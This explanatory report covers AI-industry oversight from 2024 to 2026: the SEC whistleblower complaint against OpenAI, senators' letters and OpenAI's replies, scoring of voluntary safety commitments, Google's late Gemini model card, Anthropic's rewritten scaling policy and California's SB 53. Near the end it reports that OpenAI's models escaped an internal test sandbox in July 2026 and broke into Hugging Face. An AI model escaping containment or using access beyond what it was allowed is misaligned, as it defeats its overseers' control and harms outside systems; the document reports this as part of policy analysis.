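The complaint rested mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR). The rule bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, with an exception for certain information that lawyers hold about their clients. If an employee contacts the SEC, its staff may talk to that person without asking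 the company's lawyers.

The wording "any action" is broad enough to include a contract that the company never enforces. It also covers private companies, as a case against Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, had shown the year before. Monolith's separation agreements expressly allowed former employees to file claims with government agencies, as the law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company* explains, but required certain employees to give up any whistleblower award.

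The SEC pays whistleblower awards to encourage people to come forward, so it treated Monolith's waiver of those awards as an obstacle to reporting. Monolith agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2023). The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using a similar waiver.

According to the National Law Review, a federal court in New York rejected one version of an objection a company might raise, that the SEC had no power to write a rule that covers everyone.

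OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement obligations in May would not necessarily have ended an SEC case either. The SEC penalised the engineering company KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. Monolith had told former employees that they could still collect whistleblower awards, but the SEC treated this as a reason to reduce the penalty, not to drop the case. The OpenAI whistleblowers likewise argued that enforcement was critical even if the company was already making reforms.

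The rule's main weakness for someone worried about AI safety is that it covers only securities law. Suppose an engineer believes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company has told investors nothing false about it. The engineer has no securities violation to report, so the rule does not help. If the company had told investors it had completed a safety test that it had in fact skipped, the engineer might have a fraud to report. The rule would then protect a conversation about it with the SEC, but not one with a journalist or an agency that tests AI models.

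The SEC could therefore have found OpenAI's agreements unlawful without anyone judging whether its models were safe. Any fine might also have been small for OpenAI. In May 2026 the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000, or about $1,000 for each of the 148 former employees who had signed its agreements. That was much less than many earlier penalties under the same rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). An order to notify every former employee of their rights would probably have mattered more to OpenAI than the fine.

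The SEC did not immediately comment on the complaint when it became public. Given its usual secrecy, that does not reveal whether it investigated.

### The senators' questions and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman. Four were Democrats and one was an independent. They asked 12 questions and set a deadline of 13 August for answers (U.S. Senate, 2024). The senators drew on press reports about rushed testing, the exit agreements and a security breach at OpenAI. They signed as individual members, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

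OpenAI nevertheless replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early, in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) and Press Herald reported several of his answers, and Warren and Trahan quoted others. The table shows the main questions and how far outsiders could check the answers.

| What the senators asked | What OpenAI replied | Could outsiders check it? |
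|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI honour its promise of 20 per cent of computing resources for safety research? | Yes, over several years and across the company | No; they would need internal records of computing use and a definition of safety research |
| Will it stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except for agreements in which both sides promised not to criticise each other | Partly; former staff could show their release notices, but nobody outside could count the exceptions |
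| Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from share sales? | It had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so; it did not directly answer on share sales | Not until a critic tried to sell shares |
| How can employees raise concerns? | Through an anonymous "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, among other means | Employees could confirm that it existed, but outsiders could not see how many reports came in or what happened to them |
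| Does OpenAI forbid retaliation? | Its employee handbook does, and it allows reports to any government agency | Only with a copy of the handbook, which Warren and Trahan then requested |
| Can independent experts test models before release? | It had consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o's risks | Partly; the experts could confirm their involvement, but the number does not reveal how much time or access they had |
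| Will government agencies get the next major model before release? | It was "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute | Yes; the institute could confirm or deny it |

Outsiders could best check the answers that involved someone outside OpenAI. A government institute had no reason to pretend to be negotiating, and a former employee could produce a release notice. For the other answers, outsiders had to rely mostly on the company's word.

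The senators worded their questions in a way that let Kwon answer many of them truthfully without sending any internal records. Only the last question asked for documentation, on how OpenAI planned to meet its voluntary commitments to the White House. Most of the others asked for a description, a yes or no, or a promise.

Some of what he wrote was also too vague to check. He told the senators that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve the release of models above a certain capability threshold. Warren and Trahan had to ask what the threshold was and how the board made decisions. Without knowing the threshold, an official could not tell whether a particular model should have gone to the board.

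OpenAI also described its release of former staff in two different ways. Kwon's letter mentioned the exception for mutual agreements, but a spokesperson responding to Grassley said OpenAI had voided the terms "for all current and former employees". This left it unclear whether the terms still bound people who had signed mutual agreements.

A false answer would probably have been hard to prosecute, because the five senators did not claim to be conducting a committee investigation.

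### The promise of 20 per cent

The first question in the senators' letter was about OpenAI's promise of computing power, or compute, for safety research. A company can keep such a promise as worded and still disappoint the people who relied on it. Safety researchers need compute to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with teams that train and sell products. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligent AI, which means making it act as people intend.

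The phrase "to date" limits the promise to a share of the compute secured by July 2023. If a developer had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 units over the next four years, it would owe safety research 20 units, or 2 per cent of the compute it used. The senators left out this limit and asked about "20 percent of its computing resources", as if the amount promised would grow with the company. Some news reports on the reply also left it out, including Bloomberg's and VentureBeat's *Next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks by U.S. government*.

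OpenAI's reply still limited the promise to the computing resources the company "had secured" when it made the promise, to be used over several years. OpenAI added that it had always meant the compute to support safety work throughout the company, not just in one team. Altman repeated on X that the promise covered the entire company, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

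OpenAI said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives its reading some support. However, the purpose it named was narrower than "AI safety", which could include work to stop the current version of ChatGPT from giving harmful answers. That work is useful but does little to solve the problem that Sutskever and Leike's team was studying, and counting it makes it easier for OpenAI to reach 20 per cent.

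Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment, and Saunders's account of leaders who struggled to get resources is consistent with that report. Neither proves that OpenAI broke the promise as the company later described it. The original four-year period runs until July 2027, and the announcement did not say how much compute OpenAI would provide each year. The company could have given the team very little at first and still had time to provide the total.

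To settle the matter, an official would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it had since used for safety, and which projects it counted as safety work. The senators did not request those figures. They asked OpenAI for the percentage devoted to safety research only if it did not plan to honour its commitment. OpenAI said it would honour it, so it did not have to give a number.

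### What the other letters obtained

Grassley (2024) asked for evidence more directly. His staff had spoken to OpenAI's staff on 19 and 29 July and requested records. In his letter of 1 August, he asked for copies of the revised agreements and for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced, and the basis and outcome of each.

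Grassley was the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, but he was in the minority and had no subpoena to back his request. His spokesperson said at the time of the letter that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents. The visible result was a public assurance from the company that employees could report to any government agency, and that it had updated its documents to reflect the changes made in May.

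Warren and Trahan wrote on 8 August and set a deadline two weeks later for a reply. Their questions are more useful than anything the letter is known to have produced. Kwon had mentioned the Integrity Line, so they asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They requested the handbook and the notices to former staff. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement, because someone whose contract forbids reports to the government can take little comfort from a handbook that permits them.

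The lawmakers had good reason to press for details about safety reviews. They wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, as part of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pursued the story. If lawmakers had written to either company before then, they might well have received only the denial.

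### Changes before and after the letters

OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line in March 2024 and released former staff from the non-disparagement terms in May. The senators did not write until late July, so their letters cannot have caused either change. The timing suggests that press coverage was the main reason for the release, which is also the explanation Sayidali and colleagues gave.

In July, OpenAI sent a further notice to current and former employees and updated its documents. The SEC letter became public on 13 July, Grassley's staff called on 19 July, and the five senators wrote on 22 July. Any of this pressure may have sped up OpenAI's changes, but the company had begun to withdraw the terms in May.

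The clearest change after the letters was in government testing. At the end of August, the US AI Safety Institute announced an agreement with OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before release. The senators had asked for this kind of access. But Altman said on 1 August that his team "has been working" with the institute on an agreement, so the letter may have encouraged OpenAI to announce plans it already had.

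Kwon had told the senators that the Safety and Security Committee was already reviewing OpenAI's processes. In September the committee gained the power to delay releases. In December OpenAI invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. OpenAI (2025) listed that invitation in an account of its voluntary commitments, alongside work with the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Both steps relate to the senators' questions about independent experts, but no detail in either links it to their letter.

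The letters produced a written record of what OpenAI meant by its 20 per cent promise, which it had not previously had to explain to Congress. Anyone who thought the company had broken that promise could now compare its conduct with Kwon's signed reply. Warren and Trahan did so within eight days, quoting the reply to Altman and asking for the documents behind it.

### The hearing of September 2024

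On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on insiders' views of AI oversight. Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, testified alongside former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. The other witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

Saunders accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He acknowledged that the company had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities, but saw a real risk that it would miss such capabilities in future models. He pointed to its newest system, o1, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

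His most concrete allegation was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that it had started investing in security years before it launched ChatGPT. Both statements could be true, since a company can invest in security for years and still have serious gaps.

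In their July letter, the senators had asked how OpenAI protected its models from theft and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity. Saunders gave Congress a first-hand account of how strong those protections were, which lawmakers could hardly have expected from the company. His written testimony did not include dates or documents, but a committee could have used it to request access records and security reviews from the period. Investigators could not have used such records to check his estimate that someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years.

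Saunders's public statements suggest that the release in May had some practical effect, but they do not show that people with less public support, or with current jobs at OpenAI, felt equally free to speak. He asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who came forward. He also wanted outside testing before and after a system's release, with the results shared, and an independent oversight body like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed.

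Congress did not enact the Blumenthal and Hawley proposal. Grassley took up the request for legal protection in May 2025 by introducing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

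## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments, 2023 to early 2026

When the senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 how it planned to meet its commitments to the White House, those commitments were a year old and no agency was responsible for checking them. By then companies had made further promises at a summit in Seoul, and two of them were about to sign testing agreements with a US government institute. Outsiders could usually tell whether a company had published a promised document, but seldom whether it had done the work the document described.

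### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

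The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies would carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. Finally, they would research societal risks and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

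The July commitments that referred to particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. A company that released a dangerous model slightly weaker than a competitor's could therefore argue that these commitments did not apply to it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

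In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The most demanding promise, which the UK government emphasised, was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

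| Promise | Made in | How far outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each significant new model | White House, 2023 | Easily, though the text set no deadline and let companies withhold some findings about dangerous capabilities |
| Offer rewards for reports of flaws in AI systems | White House, 2023 | Easily, since a reward scheme needs publicity to work |
| Protect model weights and detect insider threats | White House, 2023 | Hardly at all without access to the company |
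| "Empower" trust and safety teams | White House, 2023 | Not without first deciding what the word means |
| Publish a safety framework before the French summit | Seoul, 2024 | Easily, since the promise had a date |
| Explain how governments and other outsiders help assess risks | Seoul, 2024 | Fairly easily, though the text did not require names or dates |
| Stop if risks cannot stay below the thresholds | Seoul, 2024 | Only with the company's test results and a clear threshold |

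The companies could choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so a developer could keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that where the thresholds were set was crucial but hard to evaluate or write commitments about. It also criticised the commitments for not covering companies' internal use of their models.

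Participants in discussions around the French summit ran into the same difficulty, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They thought thresholds were useful only if someone could measure a model against them. General-purpose models change quickly and have little history of accidents, so nobody can estimate their risks the way engineers estimate the chance that a familiar machine will fail.

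### Government testing and the federal reporting duty

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models directly. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any other signatory of the White House commitments had shared non-public information with the government. All 16 signatories belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no sign that companies used it to share confidential information.

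Britain's AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also relied on companies to provide access. Neither institute could block a release or order a developer to hand over a model. Their tests still had an advantage over most of the promises, because officials could produce their own results instead of reading the company's. But the company decided when the testers got the model, and tests that began after release were too late to inform the decision to release it.

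Alongside these arrangements, one federal duty applied specifically to frontier developers. President Joe Biden created it in an executive order of 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government obtain information from industry for national defence. Companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their red-teaming.

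Because the duty began before release, officials could learn about models the public had never seen, but they could not use the order to stop a release on safety grounds. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. As Wang and colleagues point out, the revocation did not undo the voluntary commitments. Companies therefore remained publicly committed to sharing information with the government after their legal duty to do so ended.

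### How researchers scored sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of whether companies kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored every company yes or no on each. They split the commitment on societal risks, for example, into four indicators, including whether the company advanced safety research and whether it protected children.

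Before counting a trust and safety team as "empowered," the researchers required the company to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met that standard.

The scorers relied on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled the evidence about it. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Since two researchers studying the same documents disagreed this often, a company could plausibly dispute many of the scores.

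The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other companies.

Protection of model weights was the weakest area. The study reports an average score of 17 per cent in the abstract but 23 per cent in the results, because Palantir has a zero in one list and full marks in the detailed table. On either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws had the next-lowest average, at 34 per cent. This is harder to excuse, because a company has good reason to keep its security arrangements secret but gains nothing from hiding a reward.

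The best result, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies without models that generate audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 per cent.

#### Why public documents cannot settle the matter

The scores could be too low for some companies. Only the promise to publish reports required a company to show the public what it had done. A developer with an excellent but undisclosed programme for detecting insider threats would score the same as a developer with no programme.

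The scores could also be too high. OpenAI earned a point for limiting access to model weights to staff who needed it, but the scoring rules excluded Saunders's Senate testimony about weak controls on that access. He was describing the past, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem by December, but the score does not show whether it had.

OpenAI also received credit for advancing safety research in the year it disbanded the Superalignment team. Wang and colleagues gave points for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, got its point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A stricter rule would have required the researchers to weigh such practices against each other, and the commitments give little guidance on how to do that.

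The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better before they signed.

#### Other ways of scoring companies

On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her findings largely matched theirs, with more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing. Questioning companies directly can reveal facts they have not published, but the answers are still self-reported.

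For its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had a panel of outside experts grade whether seven companies' safety practices were good enough. The panel drew on public material and a company survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. A company could keep every promise it had made and still get a poor grade. The grades are therefore more useful than Wang and colleagues' scores for judging whether companies are safe, but less useful for judging whether they keep their commitments.

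### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google scored six of the seven available points for published reports in 2024. In late March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, known as a model card. Google promoted the model as its most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). These claims made it hard to argue that the model was too weak to fall under the White House commitments.

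The report appeared in April, almost a month after the public gained access to the model. On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

On 29 August, its British branch published a letter to Google DeepMind from 60 parliamentarians from several parties. The signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They criticised the model card as minimal and objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK institute had taken part in testing, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported. They also wanted a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations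 of future models.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It told TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

The strength of the accusation depends on which promise Google is said to have broken. The White House text required a report on each significant release but set no deadline. The stated purpose was to help users understand the systems they use, and a report published a month after release fails to do that for the first month's users. Google had called the first version a preview, but the text makes no exception for previews.

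In Seoul, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of this promise. Google's late report is weak evidence of this, because Google could have finished its tests on time and written them up late. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could also have kept the promise without any outside test before release.

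PauseAI had a better case that Google had broken its promise about outside involvement. Companies had agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and others were involved in assessing their models, so even a company that used no outside testers had to say so. Google's reports named no testers, and in the spring the company did not tell reporters whether any government was among them. By August it was willing to name the UK institute.

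When a reporter asked about timing, Google DeepMind also confirmed to TIME that the institute had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. The company's general statement about testing was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that officials had examined the model before release. The parliamentarians had no power to compel an answer, and the governments that announced the Seoul commitments had set no penalty for breaking them.

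### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before signatories at the Seoul summit agreed to produce something similar. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger protection against misuse and theft in place. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

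The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard but had weakened its promises about future models. For instance, protection against theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the industry.

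Anthropic added two kinds of public document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to proceed. The reports cover internal models when Anthropic judges that those models add significant risk. An outside expert must review a report only in narrow circumstances.

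#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

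The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that Washington now cared more about competitiveness. It doubted that any developer could meet the highest security standards alone, citing a report from the research organisation RAND that found the top standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described a further problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop development for years if staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold. That gave the company a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He did not think a long pause by Anthropic alone would be a good idea, because other developers would continue and the public might see the pause as a false alarm.

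His argument about incentives is persuasive, but it applies whenever the company that stands to lose from a rule also judges whether the rule applies. Anthropic chose to weaken the consequence, but it could instead have let someone else make the judgement. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it didn't rely more on outside reviewers because no well-established organisations existed to do the work. They reply that a commitment to use such organisations would have encouraged people to create them.

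#### Whether it broke a promise

The old policy was always less firm than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second had a broader escape clause in a footnote, which applied if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

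Critics thought this understated what had happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what.

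Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers would weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

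The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. Signatories could revise their approaches if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did at length. But they had also agreed to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. Under the new policy, as Williams and Freund read it, Anthropic could report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still go ahead. Anthropic could argue that its own model added little to that risk, but the Seoul text contains no exception for a developer whose competitors are just as dangerous.

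Anthropic did not need any official's approval to rewrite its policy. It revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### Whether the promises led to laws or delayed them

The case for voluntary commitments is that they gave legislators a workable model to copy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in taking some of the credit, but Williams and Freund also describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these rules, and the two are similar enough to make that believable.

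When Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, he wanted companies to try out safeguards so that regulators could later require them. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. His account is rare first-hand evidence that a voluntary policy changed what a company did, though he was responsible for the policy. He is unsure whether making the models this resistant was worth the effort.

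Critics say the effort drew talent and funding away from the pursuit of stronger rules. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay estimated that about 60 per cent of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into evaluations and conditional commitments. He would rather have spent it persuading governments to limit the computing power used to train models. Others in the discussion thought his estimate was too high, and Karnofsky said he had seen almost no political interest in such limits.

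Voluntary promises can also make binding rules seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can look like significant action when a company has changed nothing. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay, supported such policies but rejected them as a substitute for regulation because some developers would not adopt them and nobody would oversee them adequately.

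The claim that voluntary commitments delayed legislation would be much stronger if legislators had dropped a particular bill because companies had already made them. Political opposition explains the absence of binding federal rules at least as well. An administration that cancelled the existing reporting duty on its first day was probably not waiting to see whether voluntary commitments worked. The White House chose voluntary commitments again in its September 2026 accord with developers.

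The commitments' influence on state and European law is easier to see, but it also introduced a weakness, because a developer that must publish and follow a safety framework still writes much of the standard that officials will enforce. The developer can also leave its more ambitious promises out of that framework. Anthropic addresses its legal obligations through a Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy did not by itself change what regulators could hold it to.

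## State disclosure laws from 2024 to 2026 and the incidents they missed

California's SB 53 turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties from 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

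Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the local news site Mission Local, the bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required them to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut their models down.

OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Several of its former researchers, including William Saunders, publicly criticised that position, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers signed a letter supporting the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

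Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That cannot be his only reason, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

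Researchers whom Newsom convened after the veto wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

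The shutdown requirement did not survive. The July version of the bill required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It still required independent audits, but not until 2030. By September, legislators had dropped the audits to reduce opposition, according to a later analysis by the same committee. They had also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust who the law covered.

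Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic supported the bill but said it would have preferred federal rules. Business groups and OpenAI opposed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, concluded that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

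### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, full text in the policy database AGORA). The count includes any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

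The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and responds to serious incidents. Another subject, the risk that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight, is directly relevant to the events of July 2026. The Assembly committee noted that the law does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures. Officials therefore have no benchmark for judging whether a company's approach is good enough.

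Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, Google could not lawfully have released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, assuming the model exceeded the computing threshold. The deadline does not apply to a model that only the company's own staff use, and giving an outside tester access to a model does not count as a release.

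Large developers send their summaries of risk from internal models to the governor's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

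A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, although few outsiders would know about an incident inside a company's test systems.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives California a firmer basis than ordinary consumer law for challenging a false safety claim, because the ban applies even to statements that weren't addressed to customers.

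Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company that could face it, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Repeated violations would cost more, but a large developer could probably pay without changing its plans. The lawsuit itself might do a developer more harm, because the state could use it to obtain internal records.

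### How a voluntary policy becomes enforceable

The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow it. If a company's framework states that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and managers skip the test to meet a launch date, the state could now sue, whereas before 2026 critics could accuse the company of breaking a promise. The state would have to prove only that the company left out a step it said it would take, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt.

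This makes specific promises fairly easy to enforce, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. A promise to "commission outside tests where appropriate" would be much harder to enforce than a commitment to test every model. A company can also revise its framework, even to weaken it, without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also does not create a routine check on whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger regulation, argued that California would have to rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, made a similar point at a hearing in August 2026, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

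### Applying the incident definition to the Hugging Face breach

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at the same hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event has to fit only one of them.

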